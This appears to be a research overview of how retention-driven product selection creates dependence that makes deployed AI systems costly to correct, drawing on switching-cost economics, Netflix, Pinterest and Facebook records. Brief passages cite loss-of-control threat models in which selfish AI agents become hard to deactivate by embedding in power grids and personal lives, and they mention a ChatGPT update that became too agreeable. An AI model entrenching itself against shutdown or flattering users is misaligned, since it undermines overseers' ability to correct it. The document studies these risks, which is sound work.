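# How optimizing AI products for user retention makes them hard to correct

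## Retention targets, dependence and the cost of correcting an AI system

Retention is the share of users who are still using a product after a given time. If 1,000 people sign up for an app in January and 400 of them still open it in June, its six-month retention is 40%. Companies that run AI products for the public, from video feeds to chatbots, follow this figure closely and often choose between two versions of a product by comparing how many people each one brings back. This practice may make the product harder to correct. People who keep coming back form habits, store data in the product, arrange their work around it and sometimes grow fond of it, and whoever later has to fix a fault in it or withdraw it must deal with all of that too.

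*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) traced a "survival of the most addictive" dynamic to competitive pressure. More recent work examines the narrower question of whether people who keep the legal right to stop an AI system can still bear the consequences of stopping it.

### Why companies count returning users

A streaming service or a chatbot with a paid plan charges customers monthly, so when a customer cancels, the company loses all of that customer's later payments. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, call such losses extremely costly for streaming platforms and warn that a change can look good in a short trial and still drive subscribers away. Firms that sell to businesses report a version of retention based on revenue. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told prospective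 shareholders that its "net revenue retention" was about 900%. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), this means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, after accounting for those who cut back or left.

A business that makes its money from advertising sells its users' attention, so it needs them to return and to stay. It therefore tracks both retention and engagement, meaning how much people use a product, measured by time, clicks, messages or visits. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, warns in a risk disclosure reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* that its revenue may suffer significantly if it fails to retain users or if they engage less.

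OpenAI now earns money from ChatGPT through both subscriptions and advertisements. It began testing advertisements in February 2026, and by the end of August advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) not to optimize for time spent, but outsiders still judge the advertising business by it. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* contrasted OpenAI's hopes for advertising with a fall in daily use, from 25.2 minutes per active user in early March to 20.6 in mid-May.

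### How a feed and a chatbot serve the target

A recommender feed picks and orders the videos, posts or products that each user sees. The company shapes the feed mainly by changing the ranking algorithm, and it usually judges a change with an A/B test, in which users randomly get different versions and the company compares the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop with practitioners from 15 platforms, reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 such tests a year.

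Retention is hard to use in these tests because it takes months to observe and a single change barely moves it. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, engineers tested a new ranking model on a fifth of users in late 2024 and raised weekly retention by 0.021%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes even 0.02% as highly significant at that scale. So companies mostly rely on engagement to predict retention. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) describes how he combines the two at Netflix, giving retention more weight as tests get larger. Sigerson and colleagues discuss the standard problem, in which a team has seven days of clicks, comments and return visits and must guess how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users six months later. They add that managers weigh test results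 alongside costs and benefits that the metrics miss.

A chatbot has no feed to rank, but its maker can adjust the underlying language model or the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Sigerson and colleagues think the same forecasting problem may arise with these adjustments. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time or clicks than about whether people got done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness, and hopes they will subscribe "for the long haul".

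Added features can have the same effect. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory carries what a user has said once into later conversations. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, citing Business Insider, reports that Meta has tested chatbots that message users first, and that the project's guidelines mention "re-engagement and user retention".

### What counts as a correction

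A correction is any deliberate change to a deployed AI system by someone entitled to make it, whether the system's developer, a customer that uses the system, a regulator or a court. Corrections take five forms.

- Editing changes how a system behaves while it stays in service. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would help people think through a question such as whether to leave a partner, instead of answering it for them.
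- Rolling back restores an earlier version. OpenAI did this in 2025 after an update had made ChatGPT too agreeable.
- Restricting narrows who may use a system, or for what. A school blocks a chatbot during exams.
- Replacing puts another system in its place, as when an accounting firm moves its staff to a different supplier's assistant.
- Switching off ends the service altogether. A retailer shuts down the shopping chatbot on its website.

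A person would lose much the same things if a chatbot were withdrawn as they would if they chose to stop using it. This is how private habits affect corrections that somebody else decides, even though a person who stops using a chatbot has not corrected it.

### The argument in four steps

1. Firms select products by retention, or by engagement figures that stand in for it.
2. The selected products gather dependence, a state in which users or institutions would lose something by giving up a system because they have already built on it.
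3. Dependence raises the cost of correction.
4. Corrections then come late, in a weakened form, or not at all.

The step from selection to dependence is the easiest to doubt, because a company can raise retention either by making a product better at its job or by making it more painful to leave. An A/B test counts a returning user the same way in both cases. Selecting for retention therefore keeps changes that increase dependence along with changes that improve the product, and the resulting dependence will differ from product to product. For example, someone can use a good weather app every day without building anything on it.

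Netflix is a case in between. Its engineers train the recommender on signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, as proxies for long-term retention. In an experiment on 8.5 million subscribers, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared a frozen version of the recommender with one that kept receiving improvements for 60 days. The improvements raised the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%, and the share of sessions' first plays that came from recommendations, rather than search or a saved list, by 0.5%. Viewers therefore relied on the system slightly more as it improved. The experiment did not test whether they would have had more trouble without it afterwards.

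Several works on AI risk make the later part of the argument, that dependence on an AI system makes it hard to correct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet still find intervention hard because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions make intervention easier. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes people in charge who recognize that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to, for reasons that include lost revenue, disrupted services, powerful investors and reputations staked on the project. Only some of these reasons are dependence as defined above, since an investor can resist a shutdown on the day a product launches. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists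 society's dependence on AI among the ways governments could lose the option of restraining its development, and rates it difficult to reverse. All three works reason about what could happen, and none measures how often a correction has failed because of dependence.

### Forgone value and transition cost

Taking away a useful product always costs something, and most of that cost may be perfectly healthy. It has two parts. Forgone value is the amount by which the product beats the best alternative. Transition cost is whatever a correction costs only because of past use: moving the data, retraining the staff, relearning a skill, getting over an attachment. Write *B* for the benefit of a correction, *F* for forgone value and *T* for transition cost. The correction pays if

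*B* > *F* + *T*.

Entrenchment is a rise in *T* large enough to delay, weaken or prevent corrections that would otherwise be made. In the simplest case, *B* is larger than *F* but smaller than *F* + *T*.

A hypothetical dental practice uses an AI assistant to answer patients' messages. The assistant saves $50,000 of work a year, and the best rival product would save $44,000. But the assistant sometimes tells patients to wait when they should come in, and the resulting complaints and repeat treatments cost $10,000 a year. The rival doesn't have this fault. Replacing the assistant would give up $6,000 a year in saved work and avoid $10,000 in harm, so a practice that bought the assistant last week would switch.

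Three years later, the receptionist who knew how to sort urgent calls has left, and the assistant holds patient notes in a form that the rival cannot read. Rebuilding the call-sorting knowledge and the notes would cost a one-time $9,000. Switching would now lose money in the first year and take two and a quarter years to pay for itself, so a manager with an annual budget keeps the faulty assistant. A second practice could switch at no extra cost, but it also keeps a faulty assistant because the product saves $58,000 a year.

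| | Harm avoided in first year | Forgone value in first year | Transition cost | First-year result of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First practice, just after purchase | $10,000 | $6,000 | $0 | +$4,000 |
| First practice, three years later | $10,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | −$5,000 |
| Second practice | $10,000 | $14,000 | $0 | −$4,000 |

From outside, the two practices look alike: each knows about the fault and lives with it. Only the first one is entrenched, because only there did past use change the decision. (Economists have formal models of such costs on the customer's side, under the name of switching costs.)

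A rough way to separate forgone value from losses created by past use is to ask what a newcomer would lose. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that returning Netflix to its main algorithm of ten years ago would cut the number of days on which subscribers play something by 4%. Somebody who subscribed yesterday would also get worse recommendations, so this is mostly forgone value. Losing the memories that ChatGPT has stored about a long-standing user is a loss created by past use, because a newcomer has none to lose. This test gives the wrong answer when past use has damaged the alternatives themselves. If rival suppliers closed because everyone had settled on one product, a newcomer would suffer from their absence too, even though past use created the loss.

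### In what sense the result is unintended

A company wants its customers to stay, and it may even want leaving to be expensive because that keeps rivals out. Wanting these things doesn't mean it wants to be unable to repair its own product. OpenAI reported rolling back a bad update in the same statement in which it said it hoped for long subscriptions. The dependence is "unintended" in the sense that nobody chose it in order to prevent correction, though somebody may well have foreseen it or profited from it. Whatever the builder intended, a barrier against competitors will also hinder a hospital or regulator that wants to replace the system for safety reasons.

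In an older argument, which Hendrycks (2023) set out through a fictional scenario in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, competition favours selfish AI agents, and the savvier ones become hard to deactivate by working their way into power grids, financial systems and users' personal lives. A ranking formula with no goals can become just as hard to remove, because the company selects which versions to launch and users build on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process across whole economies, in which people lose control through a series of small decisions that are each sensible for the time or money they save.

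*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which dependence on AI can also grow without anyone intending it. Some people in the model stay able to manage without AI, which reduces their reproduction by a fraction *c* in normal generations. The others rely on AI and avoid this reduction, but when the AI fails, only the independent people reproduce. If failures occur in a share *p* of generations, these assumptions imply that a lineage mixing both types grows fastest in the long run when a share *p*/*c* of its members are independent (as long as *p* is smaller than *c*). With a 10% reduction and one failure in a hundred generations, that is one person in ten. If failures are ten times rarer, it is one in a hundred, which may be too few to keep AI under control. Reproduction is a loose stand-in for what happens in offices and homes, so these numbers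 are not predictions. The mechanism is still relevant because, in the model, greater reliability erodes the ability to do without AI.

### What could test each step

Internal company documents and records of A/B tests can show whether firms select products by retention. They reveal little about dependence, because customers who can't easily leave keep returning just as satisfied ones do. Usage data has the same limitation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows people using ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, but a good product would produce that pattern even without dependence. To find dependence, a researcher has to give a system to some people at random, later take it away, and then see how they manage compared with people who never had it.

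The best evidence for the claim that dependence raises the cost of correction is an itemized account of what an organization had to rebuild when it changed systems, or a comparison of long-standing users with new ones. Surveys record what people expect to lose, and people can be wrong about that. Researchers can use economic models to calculate how large a transition cost must be to keep a worse system in place, but they still have to measure the actual cost.

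The only way to find out whether corrections actually come late or weakened is to examine attempted corrections, such as models withdrawn, feeds changed, and systems removed under a government order. The known cases over-represent corrections that went ahead, because a correction that a company considered and quietly dropped seldom leaves a public record.

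## Economic models of why a worse system can stay in place

The simplest economic rule for when a customer changes suppliers has three quantities. Write *q*₁ for what the present product is worth to the customer after paying for it, *q*₂ for what a rival's product would be worth, and *s* for the switching cost. The customer moves only if

*q*₂ − *q*₁ > *s*.

Replacing the faulty assistant would have gained the dental practice $4,000 in the first year but cost $9,000, so the practice kept it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such switching costs to any investment in the current seller that the customer would have to repeat for a new one. Examples include learning a software package and collecting points with one airline.

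If two products start out equal, the supplier of one can let it fall behind by almost *s* before its customers leave. This rule applies only when customers replace one product with another. When a supplier repairs its own product, nobody has to switch, so *s* matters only if it changes how hard the supplier tries to make the repair.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

Firms that expect customers to get locked in compete to sign them up. In the late 1980s, Paul Klemperer, and separately Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, worked out how this affects prices. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) gives a version with two identical firms, one customer and two periods, in which neither firm can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second.

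Suppose that serving a customer costs $100 a year and that switching suppliers costs the customer $30. In the second year a rival would offer its product at $100, so the current supplier can charge just under $130 and keep the customer. Both firms anticipate that extra $30, so they compete for the customer in the first year until the price falls to $70. The customer pays about $200 over the two years, the same as without a switching cost, because the first-year discount in effect compensates for the higher second-year price in advance.

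This result breaks down under more realistic assumptions. Firms may spend the expected profit on advertising instead of discounts, and very low opening prices attract people who leave when the offer ends. Klemperer reports that switching costs raise profits and lower social welfare in most theoretical models, but concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

Farrell and Klemperer note in passing that a supplier can exploit locked-in customers through low quality just as well as through high prices. In the example, the supplier could keep its price at $100 in the second year but leave unfixed a fault that costs the customer $29. A price guarantee would not help, because future quality is hard to write into a contract.

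Switching costs protect a poor product less when old and new customers get the same product at the same price. If a company runs one chatbot for everybody, any fault it neglects also affects newcomers, who have nothing invested that would make them put up with it. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect on prices that probably applies to quality too. A firm with many captive customers gains more from charging them high prices than from winning new ones, which leaves room for an entrant that goes after newcomers only. Large market shares then tend to shrink. So switching costs should protect a poor product best in a settled market, where few people are choosing for the first time.

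### When users need one another

Some products are worth more to each user when others use them as well. Suppose a hundred people use an old product of quality 10, and each gains 0.1 for every other person on the same product. Each then gets 10 + 9.9 = 19.9. If a new product of quality 14 appears, someone who moves alone gets only 14, so nobody moves, although each would get 14 + 9.9 = 23.9 if all hundred moved together.

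No one in this example has any personal switching cost. They stay because each expects the others to stay. Once 30 people have moved, the next one gets 17.0 by moving and 16.9 by staying, so the rest will follow too. But the first person to move drops from 19.9 to 14 until others arrive. Farrell and Klemperer recount comparisons of such users to horses tied together, none of which can wander off alone, and to penguins at the edge of the ice, which all want to fish but fear that the first one in will meet a predator.

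A lone user would switch only if the new product's quality were above 19.9, about twice that of the old one. Andy Grove, then head of the chipmaker Intel, had a rougher rule of thumb that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better". Inertia is weaker when people can use both products for a while, or when one adopter is large. If an employer moves 61 of the hundred users at once, those 61 are better off immediately (20.0 against 19.9), and the other 39 then have reason to follow.

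People can also move to a new product too readily. Suppose 50 of the hundred can't leave the old product, and the other 50 are choosing for the first time, with a new product of quality 15.5 on offer. If the newcomers all choose the new product, they each get 20.4 instead of 19.9, but the 50 who are stuck each fall from 19.9 to 14.9. The newcomers gain 25 in total and the others lose 250. Economists call this excess momentum, and Farrell and Klemperer stress that both this and excess inertia are possible in theory. So we can't conclude from network effects alone that people are staying with a product too long.

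Network effects hinder some corrections much more than others. If the supplier edits the old product, all hundred users get the new version on the same day and lose no contacts. A regulator that withdraws the old product also moves everyone at once, which could solve the coordination problem if users agree on where to go. If they split evenly among four new products of quality 14, each user gets only 16.4 and is worse off than before.

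How much of this applies to AI depends on the product. A person who asks a chatbot questions in private gains little directly from its other users. But a video feed needs people who post, and an assistant that runs add-ons by outside developers attracts more developers as its audience grows.

### The QWERTY dispute

A stronger claim is that small accidents can settle which product everyone ends up with. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this could happen when users arrive one after another and each benefits from those who came before. Suppose again that each user adds 0.1 to a product's value and that, apart from this, the keenest supporters of product B value it 4 more than product A. If enough supporters of A happen to arrive early, A's lead will exceed 40 users. From then on, every new user chooses A, even the keenest supporters of B. Arthur's users ignore who will join later. Farrell and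 Klemperer point out that an early lead could matter even more if users based their expectations of who will join on past choices, though patient users who coordinated well could escape the lock-in.

Paul David's 1985 example was the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that QWERTY became dominant through "historical small events", including a prominent typing contest won by an especially good typist who happened to use it, and that it stayed dominant even though other layouts, notably Dvorak, were better. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this from 1990 onwards. They read the technical evidence against QWERTY as mixed, suggesting a disadvantage of a few percent at most. With so little to gain, trained typists might sensibly refuse to retrain even if they never used anyone else's keyboard. They also argued that early keyboards competed vigorously, and that the later arrival of a better design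 is not a market failure.

Farrell and Klemperer respond by considering new typists, who have nothing to unlearn. If QWERTY is 5% slower and a typist spends a fifth of working time typing, learning Dvorak from the start should be worth about 1% of earnings. Hardly anyone does it, so the convenience of using the common layout must be worth at least that much. The calculation assumes that QWERTY is 5% slower, which is one of the claims Liebowitz and Margolis deny. They also argued more broadly in 2001 that the software products reviewers rated higher tended to win. Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein had argued in 1999 that effective competition of this kind happens only in the rare periods when a market is open. Klemperer calls the general doubt about network effects "probably a minority" view. The dispute is hard to settle with data because each market tips only once, so there are few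 cases.

The dispute over whether QWERTY was the best keyboard available in the nineteenth century matters less for corrigible AI products than it may seem to, because entrenchment concerns the choice users face today. Typists who would choose Dvorak if they were starting afresh, but who rightly judge that retraining costs too much, are entrenched in the sense defined earlier, because past use has raised the cost of a change they would otherwise make. Liebowitz and Margolis may be right that these typists are behaving sensibly. A hospital that keeps a faulty AI system because retraining its staff would cost more than the fault may be behaving sensibly too, even though the fault remains uncorrected.

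### Products that learn from their users

Software can also improve by collecting data from the people who use it. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two ways this happens. Google Maps learns across users, since every driver's movements improve the traffic forecast for all. A smart thermostat learns within one user, because it picks up one household's habits without getting better for the neighbours. Learning within a user creates a switching cost that grows with use, because a new thermostat would have to learn the household's habits from scratch. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations is also learning within a user.

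In one model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for customers over infinitely many periods. A product's value is its stand-alone quality plus an amount that depends on how much the firm has already learned. Suppose that one year of service adds 4 to the value of either product and that nothing is left to learn after that. The incumbent has already completed that year, while the entrant is just starting but has a stand-alone quality that is higher by 2. Customers who switched to the entrant would get 2 less value in the first year and 2 more in every later year. Switching is clearly worthwhile if they value each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's.

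If the firms can set prices, the entrant wins. It charges less in the first year and earns the money back later. Hagiu and Wright's formula implies that a stand-alone lead of 0.4 would be enough, since a single loss of 4 equals a loss of 0.4 every year at that discount rate. They prove that in this basic setting the firm that creates more value over time always wins, so data alone doesn't keep a worse product in place.

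The result changes when both products must be free. With learning across users, one person's choice has no noticeable effect on how much a product learns, so each person compares the two products as they are today. The entrant then needs a stand-alone lead of 4 instead of 0.4. With learning within a user, people who look ahead would still switch at a lead of 0.4, but people who judge by the first week would also need a lead of 4. Many chatbots and nearly all feeds are free to most of their users, and a free product can't cut its price to make up for a poor start.

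Problems can also arise when a product learns in both ways at once. People then want the product they expect others to use, because it will improve fastest, and they don't want to keep starting over with new ones. This produces a network effect even if the product is free and people can leave at any time. If everybody expects the incumbent to keep its users, it can win more often than it should. Forcing it to share its data may not fix this, since an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to compete for customers now. Still, in *Data-enabled learning*, a policy summary of their work, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in.

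### When retraining preserves the fault

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) drops Hagiu and Wright's assumption that more data never makes a product worse. Its theoretical result concerns AI systems that developers retrain on data from user interactions. Users adapt strategically to the system, and their prompts reveal only part of what they want. The developer retrains greedily, choosing whatever looks best on the data so far without experimenting with alternatives. The paper deliberately studies the easy case, in which the AI and its users have the same interests.

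Even so, in every version of the problem, there is some chance that the system settles on a poor outcome because nobody tried anything better. In some versions, it can end up strictly worse than it began. The chance of a poor outcome could be very small, so the theorem doesn't establish how often real products have this problem.

A hypothetical coding assistant shows how a worse system might stay in place. It handles long requests badly, so its users learn to send short ones. The developer trains the next version on those short requests, so it gets better at them but has even fewer long ones to learn from. Users see no reason to go back to long requests, and the developer's logs no longer contain many complaints.

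*The Limitations of Model Retraining* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about models whose release changes the data they later learn from. Even when these changes are very simple, repeated retraining can converge on a model much worse than the best one available. A developer who sees performance level off after several rounds therefore can't conclude that the fault is gone. Users' workarounds are enough to create this obstacle, even if nobody stands to lose anything when the product changes, and people who have used a faulty system for years will have more workarounds.

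### Customers who check less

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) centres on a vendor's decision about whether to repair a harmful system, which none of the models above includes. The vendor sells an AI system to an organization, and a regulator can fine the vendor when there is evidence of harm.

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor first chooses how easy to make the system to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer buys if the system meets a minimum standard of auditability, and then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring costs money, but evidence of harm lets the customer recover part of its loss from the vendor, for instance by threatening to leave. This threat is weaker if leaving is difficult, so the model divides the share of the loss that the customer can recover by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost. A switching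 cost of 1 halves the share, and a switching cost of 9 cuts it to a tenth.

A locked-in customer benefits less from evidence, so it monitors less. The regulator then receives less evidence, so the vendor expects smaller fines and spends less on reducing harm. The vendor still meets the auditability standard, because otherwise it would lose the sale, but it does no more than the standard requires. Burnat and Davidson call this combination of proper paperwork and too little repair "proxy compliance".

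In their numerical example the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. Write *m* for the customer's monitoring, *e* for the amount by which the vendor reduces the probability of harm, and *a* for the strength of independent audits that need neither the vendor's permission nor the customer's effort. With the minimum auditability at 0.2 and every other constant at 1, the two choices satisfy

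*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *s*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + *a*,

except that *e* can't exceed 0.6, where no harm remains. The term exp(−0.2 − *m*) is the probability that harm leaves no usable evidence. Dividing it by 1 + *m* accounts for a further motive: a vendor that makes its system safer also gives the customer less reason to look.

Burnat and Davidson solve these equations under high lock-in, under portability (which lowers the switching cost from 9 to 1), and under portability with audits. The table also includes two cases that follow from the same equations.

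| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Audit *a* | Monitoring *m* | Harm reduction *e* | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| No switching cost (added) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Portability and audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High lock-in and audits (added) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Portability lowers expected harm by about 27%, from 0.37 to 0.27. Adding audits brings it to zero, but audits alone would do the same. Burnat and Davidson's proof shows that in this example an audit strength of about 0.42 is enough at any switching cost. Changing only the degree of lock-in moves harm between 0.21, when leaving is free, and 0.42, when leaving is impossible. Removing lock-in would therefore halve the worst-case harm but not eliminate it, because fines would still depend on evidence that is hard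 to get.

Several assumptions produce these numbers:

- The customer buys any system that meets the auditability standard, however harmful it is, so the vendor never loses a sale by leaving a fault alone.
- There is one vendor and one round of play. Reputation and rivals have no chance to discipline the vendor.
- Everyone knows how risky the system is, and each unit of effort by the vendor removes the same amount of harm. Repair is also cheap enough that removing all harm is the best outcome for society.
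- Audits at strength 1 are extremely strong. They expose the vendor to as much enforcement as certain detection would. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit for show would add very little.

The most questionable assumption is that monitoring helps the customer only by supporting a claim against the vendor. A hospital that can't replace its AI system can still have nurses double-check the output and catch mistakes before they reach a patient, so being unable to leave might lead it to monitor more. Determining which effect is stronger would require data on real customers. Burnat and Davidson present their figures as an illustration, not estimates, and suggest testing the mechanism on cases in which organizations change providers or new rules make switching easier.

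They also find that portability doesn't always make society better off, because it encourages customers to monitor, and the extra monitoring sometimes costs more than the harm it prevents. By contrast, liability for harm itself gives the vendor a reason to repair the system even when no customer is monitoring it.

### Openness and what customers learn

Burnat and Davidson take the switching cost as given. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where part of it comes from and how a vendor can influence it. In its two-period model, a company builds an application on a vendor's AI model and has to adapt that model to its own tasks. As people use the application, the company's staff learn where the AI model fails and how to get good results from it. That knowledge makes further work with the same AI model cheaper, but much of it is useless with another,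 so the company becomes locked in as its staff learn.

In the second period a rival developer offers a competing model. The original developer has by then chosen its fee and its degree of openness, meaning how much information, tooling and legal permission it gives to those who adapt its model. Openness can both strengthen and weaken lock-in. It makes the model easier to adapt, so the company uses it more and gains more knowledge that ties it to that model. But the company can also reuse published tools and configurations with the rival's model, which makes switching easier.

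Xu and colleagues identify conditions under which the developer's best choice depends on how strongly experience accumulates:

- When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost too much. The developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. They call this "Harvest".
- When learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that leaving stays expensive ("Defend").
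- When learning is very strong, it charges a low fee and opens the model partway again. The customer then gains so much experience early on that it stays despite the openness ("Dominate").

An open model does not guarantee that customers can leave. A developer may open its model because it has given up on keeping customers, or because their experience with the model will stop them from switching anyway.

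A law that required full openness could backfire. A developer that had been following the low-fee strategy could no longer keep its customers, so it would stop investing in them and raise its fee. Companies might then adapt the model less than before. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap occurs only for some parameter values in their economic model, and it can disappear if customers can transfer their experience to the rival's model. That is harder to provide than an export button, because much of the experience is staff knowledge of how one particular model behaves.

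## Company records of products chosen by how often people return

Product teams make many small changes and keep those that test well, so users can come to depend on a product without anyone having chosen that outcome. In economic models, developers decide how hard their products are to leave, which real teams seldom do.

### The selection loop

A typical team works like this:

1. It proposes a change, such as a new ranking signal or a warmer tone.
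2. It runs an A/B test on a small share of users for some days or weeks.
3. If more people came back in the group with the change, and nothing else got much worse, everyone gets the change.
4. The changed version becomes the current one, and the next test starts from there.

Each test measures only the difference from a product that already contains all the earlier changes. To measure the combined effect of those changes, a company has to keep some users on an old version, as Netflix did for 60 days. Even this comparison shows only the effects on the outcomes the company has chosen to measure.

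An invented example shows how much could build up. Give every proposed change a score *R* for its effect on retention and a score *D* for its effect on dependence, both in standard deviations from the average proposal. The team sees only *R*. Suppose that both scores follow bell curves, that the average proposal leaves dependence unchanged, and that the two scores correlate at 0.3, which is a fairly weak link. A change with retention score *R* then has an expected dependence score of 0.3 × *R*. If the team keeps the top tenth of changes by retention, it keeps those with *R* above 1.28, and their average is 1.755. So each kept change adds, on average,

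0.3 × 1.755 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations of dependence.

A team that tries 200 changes and keeps 20 increases dependence by about 10.5 standard deviations, if the effects simply add up. But about three in ten of the kept changes reduce dependence, so someone who reviewed them one at a time might not notice the overall increase.

The result depends on the assumed correlation of 0.3. If the correlation were zero, dependence would not build up on average. It could also be negative if people prefer to stay with products that let them take their work elsewhere, and then the same loop would reduce dependence. Noisy tests weaken the effect too. If half the variation in measured retention is chance, each kept change adds 0.37 standard deviations instead of 0.53. A standard deviation may also be tiny in practice, since most single changes hardly affect anything.

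The team could avoid the build-up if it could measure *D*, but *D* is hard to measure. If the team ranked changes by *R* − 0.3 × *D* and again kept the top tenth, the kept changes would add no dependence on average, and their average retention score would fall from 1.755 to 1.674, a loss of less than 5%.

In the autumn of 2018, Facebook employees proposed a public audit of features that might create habits users did not want, including "feelings of dependence" on checking the site, according to *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show* (Duffy, 2026). They suggested bringing in outside experts, but some worried that one candidate, the former Google ethicist Tristan Harris, might recommend changes that the product teams would refuse to make. Facebook never carried out the audit. A Meta spokesperson told Duffy that other research had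 informed later design changes, such as parental controls and default settings for teenagers.

### How Pinterest tunes its feed for return

On Pinterest, people browse images and save them to themed collections. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's engineers looked for early signs that an occasional visitor would become a regular one. Of the people they studied, who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks.

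The engineers turned 174 basic measures of behaviour into about a thousand candidate signs and trained a model to pick out that 4%. The model scored a future regular above a person who stayed occasional 65% to 70% of the time. The best signs were saving images, following one image to related ones (a "rabbit hole" in the paper) and exploring several subjects in depth. Skimming many subjects was a bad sign once the engineers allowed for how many images a person had seen.

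They then trained the ranking model to predict such behaviour and added the predictions to each image's score. They chose weights that kept immediate engagement level while improving measures of return. The tests on the home feed covered 1.5% of traffic and ran for three to four weeks. When the ranking favoured images that led to later downloads and screenshots, visits that included a meaningful action rose by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%.

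Pinterest's engineers at first penalized images that people opened and abandoned within a second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed return and engagement worsening among less regular users. The engineers shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and the trend in return became positive for both them and more regular users. Pinterest corrected this fault because it lowered retention, but the same check would not have caught a fault that raised retention.

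Pinterest also rewards both downloads and saves, although a download makes leaving a little easier by giving the user their own copy, while a save adds to a collection on Pinterest and gives the user more to lose. Rewarding either one raised the number of successful visits. Another reward, for images outside a person's established interests, raised the share of weekly users with at least two uses for the site by 0.18%. Those people may have more to replace if they leave, or they may just have a better product. Wang and colleagues did not measure what users would lose by leaving.

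### Fixes that Facebook weighed against engagement

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reconstructed the change from internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Facebook then arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible.

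Zuckerberg predicted publicly that people would spend less time on Facebook, and they did. Tests in August 2018 also found that the fall in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. In a 2021 note, which appears in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*, he cited the expected drop in time spent as evidence that Facebook did not put profit before well-being. That is weak evidence, because a company can also gain when people come back more often for shorter visits.

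The new ranking rewarded posts that started arguments. Data scientists at Facebook found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

Facebook staff responsible for improving content quality proposed removing a boost for posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down long chains of users. Early tests on health and civic posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. In April 2020 she told colleagues that he was open to testing this, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." About sixteen months later, Facebook announced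 that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts.

In this case an engagement target held back a correction, though the evidence for Zuckerberg's reasoning is Stepanov's summary of a meeting. The role of dependence is much less clear. A feed with fewer viral reshares would probably draw fewer comments from new users too, so most of the loss of engagement that Facebook feared did not come from past use.

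Publishers relied on Facebook's feed for traffic. Facebook expected its 2018 change to the feed to hurt many of them but made it anyway, because Facebook itself would not suffer the harm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and Topix, a community news site that got most of its traffic from Facebook, lost 53%. Dependence is more likely to block a correction when the people who would suffer can make the decision or put pressure on whoever does.

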